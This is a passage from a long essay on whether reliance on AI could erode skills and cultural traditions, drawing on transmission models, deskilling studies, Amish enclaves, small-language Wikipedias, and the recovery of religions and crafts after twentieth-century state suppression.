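| Substitute | 3.21 below | 0.24 above | 616 |

Everyone in the next generation copies the best learner, so the group's average skill rises each generation by the number in the third column. Substitution therefore gives the best result for the average person now but the slowest progress for the group. Complementary use speeds up the group's progress.

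Zhong and colleagues ran this as a simulation of 1,000 people, with other starting values (α = 1 and β = 0.5). At the start, 10% of the people were complement users in one condition and substitute users in the other. The rest could adopt the AI habits of anyone they met, and were more likely to if that person was more skilled. Over 100 repetitions, the substitute population had the higher median skill at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

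A generation here is one round of learning, so the reversal takes 450 years if a round lasts 25 years, and 54 years if it is a three-year apprenticeship after which each cohort trains the next. The results also depend on the starting values. With the values used in the simulation, Henrich's formula gives almost the same progress per generation for complementary use (2.76) as for no AI (2.74), while substitution still halves it. The large advantage of complementary use over no AI in the table depends on the skill being hard to copy.

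Zhong and colleagues find that when people with all three habits mix in one population, substitution is the only stable outcome. In the worked example, a person who gives up substitution falls from 3.21 below the teacher to 5.05 or 6.42 below. Her choice might give the next generation better teachers, but she gains nothing from them. People who substitute also benefit from other people's experiments, since they too can copy an outstanding practitioner who works without AI.

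Group boundaries can change this outcome. Another simulation divided the 1,000 people into three groups, one without AI, one with some complement users and one with some substitute users. Everyone learned the skill itself from the best person in their own group. When people mostly met members of their own group (85% of encounters in one run), complementary use eventually spread to all three groups, because the group that relied on substitution had fallen behind and its members copied the habits of more skilled outsiders. When people could meet anyone, substitution took over again before a difference in skill between the groups could appear.

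A wider test found that the boundary had to be even stronger, with more than about 90% of encounters inside the group. That test also used milder temptations, in which substitution cut α by 30% and β by 75%, while complementary use cut α by 20% and β by 50%. If α and β started at the same values as in the main simulation, a person gained only about a sixth as much by switching to substitution as in the 50% case. Groups may need even firmer boundaries when the temptation is as large as in the table. A monastery or a strict guild might maintain such a boundary, but a profession whose members all read the same websites probably could not.

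### What the model leaves out

In the worked example, skill keeps rising under substitution, although Zhong and colleagues call their subject "cultural collapse". Halving both α and β halves the rate of progress but leaves the break-even number unchanged. Substitution would even slow the decline of a skill in a group too small to keep it. To cause a loss in this model, AI would have to reduce the spread of results by a larger proportion than it reduces mistakes.

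The damage is also easy to reverse in principle. If everyone gave up AI at once, α and β would return to their old values, and progress would resume from the best practitioner's skill level at that time. People don't do this because anyone who stops alone falls behind. The model therefore describes a failure of coordination, the fourth condition of reversal, more than a loss of ability.

AI could cause a real loss in another way, by reducing N. A person who has a machine make the nets no longer learns to make them. If 400 of the 1,000 learners in the example drop out for this reason, N falls to 600, just below break-even, and average skill starts to fall very slightly with each generation. Zhong and colleagues keep the number of learners fixed, so their results do not cover this case, although it is the one most like Henrich's Tasmania.

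Another assumption has the opposite effect. In the model, AI changes how well people copy each other but never contributes a better technique for them to copy. The history of Go after AlphaGo shows that AI can contribute one. If a program plays, or weaves, better than any living person, people can learn from it and skill can jump within one generation. Zhong and colleagues accept that AI can help people reach the best solution faster when the goal is clear. They expect the long-term risk to be in open-ended fields, where progress means finding something nobody was looking for. They also mention that people using AI might get through many more rounds of learning in the same time and reach a very high level before progress stalled.

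They acknowledge that neither Henrich's model nor their extension has strong quantitative support. The proportions of 50%, 20% and 5% are illustrations. Their simulated people also all use one general AI system in fixed ways, whereas real users compare several systems and developers keep changing them. Experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but they mostly measure a single task, while the model covers many generations.

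### Evidence that people lose skills, or fail to gain them

Studies of actual workers and students have begun to test the models' assumption that relying on AI weakens a person's own ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one growth that could turn into cancer fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648.

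A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study does not prove that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the clinics did many more examinations in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may have contributed. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised in more than 2,000 procedures, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able.

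*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most early in their careers. All completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Within that group, those who handed the coding over to the assistant tended to score worst, while those who asked it to explain the ideas did much better. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

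The best-known study of student writers is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), a preprint with 54 participants. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain also showed weaker connections between regions among ChatGPT users. This second result is hard to interpret, because people who do less of a task would be expected to show less of the brain activity it involves.

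This study comes closest to testing whether ability returns when AI is taken away. In a later session, nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it. Their brain activity was still weaker in some respects than that of people who had practised writing unaided, and seven of the nine could not quote from their new essays. But nine people in a single session is very little evidence, and they had also practised writing unaided less than the comparison group. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, and the programmers took their quiz straight after the task. None of these studies followed people through months of work without AI, so they cannot show whether any loss of ability is temporary or lasting.

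### One person's lapse and a broken chain

Even a lasting loss of skill in one person need not affect the culture. A doctor who has become less skilled can retrain, or a colleague can take over her teaching. A skill disappears from the culture only when the people who have it stop working before anyone has learned it from them. The experiment on programmers was small and brief, but its result is in one respect more worrying than the one for doctors, because it concerns people who were still learning. Experienced colleagues cannot pass on a skill to juniors who let a machine do the tasks they would have practiced on.

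Such a break would take a long time to show. Suppose a profession stopped training people to work without AI in 2026, when its youngest members had 30 years of work ahead of them. Some practitioners who had learned the old way would remain until about 2056, and for most of that time a hospital or firm could recover the skill by asking them to teach it. A survey of the whole profession might show only a slow decline even after no one under forty could teach the skill.

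Specialised societies may be more likely to lose skills than their size suggests. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* presents a model in which dividing a population into specialist guilds allows a more complex culture but makes losses more likely. The paper suggests that the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had several thousand people at its height, may have been too small to support its specialists once contact with other Norse populations ended. This interpretation is new, and there are already many other explanations for the settlement's disappearance. Still, a modern country of millions sometimes has only a few dozen people who can build an organ or cast a bell, and the risk of losing those crafts depends on that smaller number.

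### AI as a teacher

AI might also save skills that are dying out. In the worked example of Henrich's formula, complementary use lowers the break-even number of learners from 616 to 204. In a community with 300 learners, the skill would decline by 0.72 per generation without AI and improve by 0.37 with it. AI tutors could also raise the number of learners, N, by reaching people who live far from any expert. Someone learning an endangered language with nobody to talk to may prefer an imperfect AI partner to none.

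How much a chatbot can help preserve a skill depends on what its practitioners leave behind. A chatbot can explain a written pattern for lace because thousands of people have described lace in print. It has much less material on a technique that only three elderly people know and have never put into words. Someone has to film them, question them and check the chatbot's answers with them while they are still alive. After they die, learners have to work from documents alone, which is harder.

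Learners also need a reason to take the lessons. The Polar Inuit had an obvious one, since a kayak brought in food. A trainee programmer can ask an AI assistant to explain the code or to write it, and when a deadline is close, having it written is quicker. Employers and teachers can give trainees a reason to learn by setting aside time for unaided practice and testing them on it, much as airlines require pilots to show that they can fly by hand. They have to pay for that time now, while the people who would find nobody left to teach the skill are those in charge decades later.

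## Enclaves and subcultures that keep other ways of life going

The Polar Inuit could recover the kayak because people on Baffin Island still built it. An enclave within a modern society can likewise keep up a practice that its neighbours abandon, so that they can recover it later. The enclave might be a monastery, a farming sect or a few streets where families still speak their grandparents' language. It resembles what ecologists call a refugium, a place where a species survives while conditions elsewhere kill it, and from which it may later spread.

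### What an enclave needs

To last, an enclave has to keep enough of its children. If each couple has five children and 85% of them stay as adults, each couple leaves 4.25 adults and the community more than doubles in a generation. It could lose 60% of its children and still hold steady. If couples have only two children, the same 85% leaves 1.7 adults per couple, and the community shrinks by almost half in four generations. (These sums ignore early deaths, converts and people who never marry.) The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States, relied on converts and on orphans they took in, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today.

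Members also need a boundary, such as a language, a style of dress or distance from outsiders. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a habit that was beneficial only in the long run survived where people mostly met members of their own group. A boundary is hard to keep without a suitable income, because people who work for outsiders all day tend to adopt their language and start using phones as they do.

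Enclaves also survive much more easily when the state tolerates them, though some religious communities have lasted even under persecution. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Communities without such protection are more vulnerable. The growing Tibetan city of Rongwo has already covered land that belonged to speakers of a small language called Manegacha. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that speakers of endangered languages usually cannot improve their situation because political institutions exclude them, and that AI will not change this.

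### How the Old Order Amish have grown

The Amish are a Christian community whose ancestors came to North America from German-speaking Europe. They baptise people as adults, mostly speak a German dialect at home and travel by horse and buggy. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, which covers all the horse-and-buggy groups, estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026. That is 10,245 more than a year earlier and 32% more than in 2017. Few outsiders join. The population grows because families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

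The Young Center says that the population doubles about every 20 years. It grew by 2.5% over the past year, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years. One year's estimate may be off, but the difference matters for long-term projections.

The Amish live in 3,285 church districts of about 20 to 40 households each. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, often to find affordable farmland or suitable work, but sometimes to resolve a quarrel within a church. So people who disagree can move away and remain Amish. The way of life can also survive the failure of a settlement. When one in Argentina broke up, some of its families moved to similar settlements elsewhere.

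Amish people are selective about new technology. Each district has its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, work and equipment. Members usually review it twice a year, before communion, and changes need broad agreement. They often let a few people try a new device while others watch how it affects family life. Many districts decided that a telephone in the kitchen would interrupt meals and replace visits. But businesses need to take orders and parents need to reach a doctor, so several households may share a telephone in a shed. Many Amish people also ride in hired cars but are not allowed to own one, because car owners could easily live further apart and see less of each other.

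With these compromises, the Amish have changed a good deal, though more slowly than their neighbours and mostly by choice. They may yet disagree about how far to go. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that several new factions have formed in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the largest settlement, and that some are much more progressive than others. The official count includes only groups that have kept the horse and buggy, so it would exclude any faction that adopted cars, and it omits some people whose grandparents used a buggy.

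### Mountain ballads and Shaker chairs

Between 1916 and 1918, the English folk-song collector Cecil Sharp and his assistant, Maud Karpeles, wrote down more than a thousand tunes in the southern Appalachian Mountains, many of them versions of ballads that settlers had brought from Britain. One song, "Pretty Saro", seems to have died out in England, but mountain families still sang it. Folk-revival singers on both sides of the Atlantic learned from such collections, and Bob Dylan recorded "Pretty Saro" in 1970.

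The songs spread because the singers were willing to perform for a stranger and because city audiences later wanted them. Sharp was looking for songs with English roots and largely passed over hymns, banjo tunes and the music of Black Appalachians, so city audiences heard an outsider's selection that was much narrower than what people in the mountains sang.

The Shakers' furniture style also spread into the wider culture, but their own community has almost disappeared. Museums keep their plain wooden chairs and furniture companies copy them. Hardly anyone who buys a copy wants to take up the Shakers' celibacy or common ownership of property.

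### How subcultures fade without a ban

The market can also weaken a subculture that is still alive. Shops sell the parts that outsiders can see or hear, such as a haircut or a kind of guitar music, so customers can enjoy them without joining. Members then lose a way of recognising each other. The most talented members may also start making what outsiders like, because outsiders pay better.

Many newer subcultures have no physical home and meet on websites they don't own. In 2019 Yahoo announced that it would delete the messages and files in Yahoo Groups, where hobbyists had met for nearly two decades, and it closed the service the following year. The hobbyists kept their skills, but many lost both their archive and their means of finding each other. Even if a platform stays open, a subculture can decline when a new ranking system stops showing its posts to potential members.

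### Small languages on Wikipedia

A language can also lose its place online while people still speak it at home. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and machine translations have overwhelmed many of the small ones, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained such text.

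Developers train translation software on these pages. In 2022 a German research team found 27 languages for which Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source of text. Bad pages can therefore lead to bad translation software, which people use to write more bad pages. Nobody knows how far this has gone, partly because companies keep much of their training data secret.

In September 2025, Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) records that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. The site was already neglected when AI translators made it harmful by frequently filling the gap with nonsense.

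Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador with only 1,135 native speakers, gained its own Wikipedia edition in 2026. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a collective of elders, activists and new speakers spent several years running workshops where people coined words and learned to use the editing tools. They succeeded despite the small number of speakers because some of them badly wanted the site and had organised themselves to build it.

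Larger languages can be short of volunteers too. Gujarati has tens of millions of speakers, but in May 2026 its Wikipedia had 84 active editors and three administrators for about 30,800 articles, according to *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on Diff, a blog for the Wikipedia community. That is too few people to run a project for cleaning up AI-generated text, as English Wikipedia does.

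Machine translation helps when somebody checks it. Diff also reports on a tool that drafts translations for editors to correct. Across India's language editions, the number of articles made with it rose from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years. Editors deleted these articles less often than ones written from scratch. In Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), the founder of a group of paid translators describes the group's own evaluation of 119 articles. The translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and between 5% and 6% of the errors had altered the meaning.

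AI translations into minority languages sometimes contain errors that only a native speaker would notice. At a workshop in Taiwan, organisers asked the chatbot Grok to translate a paragraph into Seediq, an Indigenous language with four dialect communities. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) reports that Seediq reviewers could mostly understand the result, but it mixed features of different dialects. A learner with no Seediq relatives might take the mixture for the real language, and if enough learners did, it could become the usual form online. Speakers could help guard against this by controlling the software. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers in Canada's Inuit regions want communities to keep ownership of Inuktitut language technology.

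### Hanson's case that the world has too few cultures

Hanson, the economist who criticised MacAskill's account of lock-in, thinks that the decline of separate cultures endangers everyone. *Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Hanson draws an analogy with biology. In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he writes that evolution improves the defining features of species faster when there are many small species. Competition between many peoples would similarly correct harmful customs, a safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues also describe.

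Hanson believes this correction has nearly stopped, because few rival cultures are left and wealth, health and peace allow a culture to survive its mistakes. Activists also keep changing its norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He calls the result cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as a symptom. He thinks the main remaining pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

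Hanson therefore suggests that the Amish and the Mennonites, a related Christian group, could dominate the world in a few centuries. If the Amish doubled every 20 years for 300 years, there would be nearly 14 billion of them. At last year's growth rate, there would be about 680 million. They would need far more land and work, and some of their descendants would probably become more liberal. Hanson calls the projection naive, though he considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

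*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic objection. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection between cultures would be working as it should, so it is unclear what would have gone wrong for humanity. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage. That gives people in liberal societies good reason to worry, but it is a narrower claim than that humanity's means of improving itself has broken.

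Ideas can also spread without anyone's descendants dying out. Many societies gave up slavery because of argument, revolt and political pressure, and their populations lived on. People can see that a neighbouring country's schools work better and copy them. This corrects mistakes much faster than differences in birth rates do, but people still need other ways of life to compare with their own. Hanson's worry about lost variety is therefore stronger than his worry about weak selection. The internet has produced many new subcultures, which may help, though their members mostly live under the same laws and send their children to the same schools as everyone else.

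### Leaving more easily, or not at all

AI could draw people out of enclaves. A teenager with a phone could find entertainment made to suit her, an AI companion that will answer any number of questions, and practical advice on how to leave. This would be a great benefit to someone who is unhappy or mistreated. A community with families as large as those of the Amish would shrink only if the share of children who leave rose from 15% to more than 60%. An enclave whose families have two or three children would shrink at a much lower rate of departure.

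AI could also make enclaves much harder to leave. At present a small community has few good writers and teachers, so its children read and watch many of the same things as other children. AI could write thousands of novels that suit the community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If AI also did most paid work and governments distributed the proceeds, members would no longer need qualifications or jobs from outside. Some people concerned about AI imagine Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. If medicine had greatly extended life by then, the elders who set the rules might still be in charge.

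For this scenario to happen, AI systems would have to do what their users want, the wealth they create would have to reach ordinary people, and governments would have to let parents shut out other views. The community would also depend on software that outsiders could alter, unless it learned to build and maintain its own. Even if no one could leave, the community might still change. Today the members who most dislike the rules can leave, which removes many of the people most likely to change them. If they had to stay, they might press for reform, although close surveillance could stop them from finding each other.

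Children in such a sealed community could become practically unable to change their way of life, even though every alternative survived outside, because they would not know enough about the alternatives to want them. Outsiders would also lose something, since the community could hardly teach them its skills or receive a visitor like Sharp.

An open enclave keeps a change in the mainstream from being universal and makes it easier to reverse, but usually doesn't reverse it. A farmer in Ohio who wants to plough with horses can learn from an Amish neighbour instead of working from old manuals. Few farmers want to, so farming in the state remains mechanised. The Amish are also only roughly one in 900 people in the United States and Canada. If millions of people suddenly wanted to farm as they do, it would take decades to train them and breed enough horses.

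Enclaves also preserve what their own members value, which may not be what other people later miss. The Amish keep up farming with horses, quilting and hymn singing, but they have no reason to preserve investigative journalism or screenwriting. If people someday want to relearn how to do such work without AI, they will need a group that kept doing it. Youth movements against AI might supply some of that group's members, but the members would have to earn a living from the work and train successors while most of their competitors used AI.

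## Traditions that returned after states suppressed them

An open enclave survives partly because the surrounding society leaves it alone. Several twentieth-century governments instead used prisons, confiscation and control of the schools to try to destroy a religion, an art or the outlook of a whole class. Most of the traditions they attacked came back, at least in part, even though these governments should have had the best chance of changing a culture permanently. The clearest exceptions were in two places where the pressure was comparatively mild.

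### Albania's ban on religion

Enver Hoxha's communist government took power in Albania in 1944, seized most religious property and executed or imprisoned many clergy. In 1967 it banned religion, even in private. By that May, religious bodies had given up all 2,169 of the country's churches, mosques, cloisters and shrines, according to the Library of Congress' *Hoxha's Antireligious Campaign*. A 1977 law set prison terms of three to ten years for producing or storing religious literature. During Lent and Ramadan, officials handed out dairy products and other forbidden foods in schools and workplaces, then publicly denounced people who refused them.

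The campaign also made parents afraid to pass on their faith, because their children might tell others. Some people still worshipped secretly, and in 1980 a court gave a Jesuit priest a life sentence for baptising his nephew's newborn twins. The ruling party itself doubted that it had eliminated religion. *Church and State in Albania* recounts that in 1973 the party's daily newspaper criticised people who thought religion had disappeared.

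Albania's government lifted its ban on religion in December 1990, after 23 years. According to the Library of Congress' *The Revival of Religion*, religious leaders estimated that 95% of mosques and churches had been razed or gutted, and the number of Catholic priests had fallen from 300 in 1944 to 30 by early 1992. Local people started rebuilding almost at once. Clayer's (2003) *God in the “Land of the Mercedes”* describes a saint's mausoleum near the Greek border that was standing again by April 1991. The old pattern of Muslim, Orthodox and Catholic districts also reappeared quickly. In the 2023 census, only 85,311 people said they were atheists, about 4% of the two million whose answers appear in the government's list of religious beliefs.

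The religion that returned was different from the one Hoxha had banned. Clayer cites a survey published in 1999 in which 90% of respondents believed in God, but only 12% went to a place of worship every week. Much of the teaching came from abroad. In 1995 only 14% of the Catholic clerics working in Albania were from Albania itself, and more than half came from Italy. Foreign sources supplied 90% of the main Muslim organisation's budget in the early 1990s. Foreign Islamic groups also ran its colleges, so a young man whose grandfather had belonged to a local dervish order might learn his religion at a college paid for by Kuwaitis.

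It is less clear that the ban backfired. The Library of Congress calls it probably counterproductive, because marriages between Muslims and Christians had not been uncommon earlier, but a study in the 1980s found that more than 95% of young Albanians chose spouses of their own religious background. Clayer, however, writes that mixed marriages had remained rare outside the urban elite. If Clayer is right, Hoxha's campaign failed to remove the boundaries between the religions but did not strengthen them.

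### Orthodox Christianity in Russia

The Soviet campaign lasted much longer, though its severity varied. The Russian Orthodox Church had about 50,000 churches before the revolution of 1917, and only a few hundred were open by 1939. Yet more than half of adults said in the 1937 census that they were believers, and Stalin suppressed the results. He let many churches reopen during the Second World War, but Khrushchev closed thousands again around 1960. By the time the state eased its pressure in the late 1980s, three generations had gone through atheist schools.

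Many Russians then returned to Orthodoxy in name. Between 1991 and 2008, the share of adults who identified as Orthodox rose from 31% to 72%, according to Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014). Belief in God rose from 38% to 56%, so at least 16% of adults in 2008 must have called themselves Orthodox without saying they believed in God. In the same surveys, the share who attended services at least once a month was 2% in 1991, 9% in 1998 and 7% in 2008.

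Pew Research Center's *Orthodox Christians in Europe more likely to believe than practice their religion* describes the whole region with a phrase based on the sociologist Grace Davie's work, "believing and belonging without behaving". Orthodoxy is again part of how Russians describe themselves, but most people spend little of their week practicing it. Attendance before 1917 is an awkward standard for judging the recovery, because the law had long required Orthodox subjects to confess and take communion every year.

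### Religion in China and dance in Cambodia

In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, China's Red Guards and officials closed almost every temple, mosque and church that was still open. The government began to allow worship again in the late 1970s. China had about a million Protestants in 1949, and the government counted 38 million in 2018. Lay preachers had kept the faith going in private homes, where they needed no church building or ordained minister. But the separate Protestant denominations, which the government had merged in 1958, mostly did not return.

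*Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025) measures which words appeared in similar contexts in Chinese state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019. During the Cultural Revolution, propaganda quickly changed how these media portrayed men and women, but traces of traditional gender roles reappeared in later decades. These results reflect what editors printed, which may differ from what readers believed.

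Cambodian court dance came much closer to extinction. Dancers had trained from childhood in the royal palace, where teachers bent their fingers and pushed their limbs into position. By the usual estimate, about nine in ten performers died under Khmer Rouge rule, from April 1975 to January 1979. They left few written instructions. Some survivors met in Phnom Penh, pieced the dances together from what each remembered and began to teach children again. Others taught in refugee camps on the Thai border.

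In 2003 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, recognised the dance as a masterpiece of humanity's heritage. But some of the repertoire is lost, and dancers now train at a state school and often perform shortened pieces for tourists. The revival also depended on the regime's collapse after less than four years. If the regime had lasted thirty years, few of the remaining teachers would have outlived it.

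### What Chinese families kept through two revolutions

Besides temples, the Chinese government attacked the attitudes that well-off rural families handed down about work, learning and money. The working paper *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) traced three generations of such families. Around the start of the Communist Revolution, officials had labelled each rural household by class, for example as landlords or poor peasants. The researchers linked those labels to the descendants' answers to a large household survey in 2010. They counted landlords and rich peasants, roughly the top tenth of the population, as the old elite.

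Landlords in China had owned more than six times as much land as other people. The Land Reform of 1947 to 1953 redistributed their land, and in 192 of the 285 counties with complete figures, poor peasants ended up with more land per head than landlords. The average county's Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.5 to below 0.1. Collectivisation, which began in 1956, then ended private ownership of land. During the Cultural Revolution, universities and many high schools stopped normal teaching, and those that stayed open often turned away children from landlord families.

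This worked for one generation. Children of the old elite had once been about ten percentage points more likely than others to finish secondary school, but those born after 1955 were less likely to. The elite's children were also more likely to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961 and less likely to join the Communist Party. In 2010 they earned about 15% less than their peers.

The grandchildren, born between 1965 and 1990, were ahead again. They earned about 17% more than people of the same age in the same county whose grandparents had not belonged to the elite, and they had spent three-quarters of a year longer in school. Alesina and colleagues estimate that they had a 13.4% chance of being in the top tenth by income, a moderate advantage over the 10% expected if grandparents made no difference. The equivalent estimates are 14.1% for the United States and 11.1% for Canada, neither of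 which had such a revolution.

The grandchildren were also more likely to say that being rich mattered to them, that the economy needs greater inequality to thrive, that fair competition is essential to good relations between people, and that hard work is the main cause of success. They worked about 200 more hours a year than their peers.

Alesina and colleagues argue that families passed down these beliefs. The gap in attitudes was widest among grandchildren who lived with their parents, and it practically disappeared among those whose parents had died. Adolescents who had never had a job showed similar differences, so the attitudes probably didn't result only from higher pay. When the researchers controlled for attitudes and education, the income gap shrank from 1,948 yuan a year to 227.

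The generation in between grew up when praising hard work for profit was dangerous. Even in 2010, its members were no more likely than their peers to express such views, but they worked longer hours. Alesina and colleagues infer that these parents kept their convictions private and passed them on through their behavior.

The evidence for family transmission is only suggestive. The researchers treat a parent's early death as a matter of chance, but it can disrupt a child's schooling and income, which might affect attitudes independently of family transmission. They have no direct evidence on whether inherited personality traits contributed. They also warn against reading too much into the 89% figure, because the factors they adjusted for are related to one another.

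The old attitudes were also useful again by the time the grandchildren grew up, because China began to reopen its markets in 1978. The income gap was larger among people who had spent more of their careers under the reforms. If private business had stayed illegal, a fourth generation might have had less reason to learn its grandparents' habits.

The revolutions did have lasting effects on whole communities. Counties where land was most unequally divided before the Land Reform had relatively equal housing by 2000, and in 2010 their residents disapproved of inequality more than people elsewhere did. The old elite's descendants regained their position, while public opinion around them had turned against inequality. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, found a similar pattern after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Elite families recovered, partly by steering their sons towards the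 civil service examinations, but the regions that had suffered the most destruction remained worse off.

### Eastern Germany and the Czech lands

East Germany's communist government put pressure on churchgoers but never banned the churches. Teenagers who were active in church could lose their chance to go to university. From 1954 the government also promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular alternative to confirmation in which fourteen-year-olds pledged loyalty to socialism and then went home to a family party with presents. Within about five years most families had adopted it. Around nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church in 1950, but only about three in ten did when the regime fell in 1989.

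East Germans could easily have returned to church. Thousands of pastors were still working, nobody had destroyed the Bibles, and churches in West Germany shared their language and had money to help. Yet church membership kept falling, and in a 2008 survey more than half of eastern Germans said they did not believe in God. Many families still celebrate the *Jugendweihe*, without the socialist pledge, although officials no longer care whether they do.

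In the Czech lands, the communist government was harsher towards the Catholic Church and sent many priests and nuns to prison or labour camps. About three-quarters of Czechs were Catholic in 1950, 39% in 1991 and roughly 10% in 2011, though many people left the census question blank in 2011. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* found that religion had regained importance in much of the formerly communist region. But a Pew passage quoted in Christianity Today lists the Czech Republic among the Catholic countries where religious identification did not rise markedly. Poland is also on that list, but most Poles had remained Catholic under communism, so the church there had far less to recover.

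The communist governments may not have caused all of these losses. Many Protestants in eastern Germany already rarely went to church in 1900. More than a million Czechs left the Catholic Church in the years after 1918, partly because they associated it with the Habsburg emperors who had ruled them. Churches in western Europe have also lost members without communist rule.

### Why some traditions returned and others did not

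The table compares the six cases of religion and dance. Its descriptions of teachers and texts are rough, since a country might have plenty of prayer books but hardly anyone trained to lead a service.

| Tradition | Length of suppression | Living teachers | Practitioners abroad | Surviving texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion in Albania | 23 years of total ban | Very few | Many | Mostly abroad | Belief and identity returned, with foreign clergy and money |
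| Orthodoxy in Russia | About 70 years, varying in severity | Some clergy | Many | Yes | Identity returned, regular attendance did not |
| Religion in China | About 12 years of near-total closure | Many lay believers | Many | Yes | Returned, with many more Protestants than before |
| Cambodian court dance | Under 4 years | About one in ten performers | A few | Hardly any | Revived with a smaller repertoire |
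| Religion in eastern Germany | About 40 years, without a ban | Many | Many | Yes | Did not return |
| Religion in the Czech lands | About 40 years, without a ban | Some clergy | Many | Yes | Did not return |

The clearest difference among the six cases is whether people had a reason to want the tradition back once they were free to have it. For many Russians, being Orthodox had become part of being Russian, and for Albanians religion marked which community a family belonged to. Czechs could be patriotic without the Catholic Church, and patriots often opposed it. The length of suppression does not explain the outcomes, since Russians returned to Orthodoxy, at least in name, after the longest campaign. A shortage of teachers or texts does not explain them either, because eastern Germany had more of both than Albania or Cambodia. Six cases are too few to prove that wanting the tradition back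 made the difference, and that wish is easier to recognise after people have acted on it.

A tradition can still die for lack of teachers when its rules reserve an essential role for a few people. The Cathars, a Christian movement in medieval France and Italy, believed that salvation required a rite that only their ordained members could perform. The Inquisition hunted them down and had the last known ordained member in southern France burned in 1321. After that, nobody there could ordain a successor, however many sympathisers remained.

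Japan's rulers banned Christianity in 1614 and killed or expelled the priests. But Catholic doctrine lets an ordinary person baptise, and villagers near Nagasaki baptised their children in secret for more than two hundred years. In 1865 some of them revealed themselves to a French priest. By then their prayers included Latin and Portuguese words they no longer understood. After the government stopped enforcing the ban in 1873, many joined the Catholic Church, while others kept to the version of the faith their parents had taught them.

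### How AI differs from a hostile government

These recoveries give some reason to expect that people could also undo cultural changes caused by AI. People can write letters without a chatbot and teach their children to draw without risking prison. A government that wants to destroy a tradition has to pursue everyone who practises it, whereas AI companies gain little by pursuing the few people who ignore their products. If Albanians could bring religion back after Hoxha, a tradition that faces only a cheaper substitute should have a much better chance of recovering.

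This argument is convincing for traditions that some people actively want to keep. It is weaker for those that people give up without much regret, because it assumes that the harshest pressure causes the most lasting change. In eastern Germany, modest penalties and an appealing substitute had a longer-lasting effect than Albania's total ban, though the comparison is imperfect because people there had already begun leaving the churches. People can also abandon a tradition freely and not return to it for decades. In the Netherlands, where no government campaigned against religion, more than half of adults now belong to no religious group.

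Suppressing a tradition by force can also give people a reason to hold on to it. Albanians knew who had closed their churches, and when the ban ended in December 1990, thousands of Christians went to Christmas services. When a tradition fades gradually because people choose something more convenient, they have no one obvious to blame, and the change has no clear end date. But coercion does not always cause resentment. Clayer notes that young Albanians who had grown up with atheism often found it natural. People raised with AI may likewise come to prefer what it gives them.

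AI-driven change also differs from state suppression in what children can observe. If Alesina and colleagues are right, the Chinese parents passed on forbidden attitudes by continuing to work hard in front of their children. A parent who has AI write every condolence letter may value such letters as much as her own mother did, but her child never sees her struggle over one and so has no comparable example to copy.

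The recoveries also required governments to fall or change their policies, and most drew on people those governments could not reach, such as Albania's émigré clergy. AI may leave fewer people out of reach, because the same products are on sale in most countries. The collapse of one AI company would not end the change the way the fall of a regime ends a ban, because its customers can move to another company. Competition does leave people some choice, because a company can profit by selling tools to those who dislike the prevailing ones.

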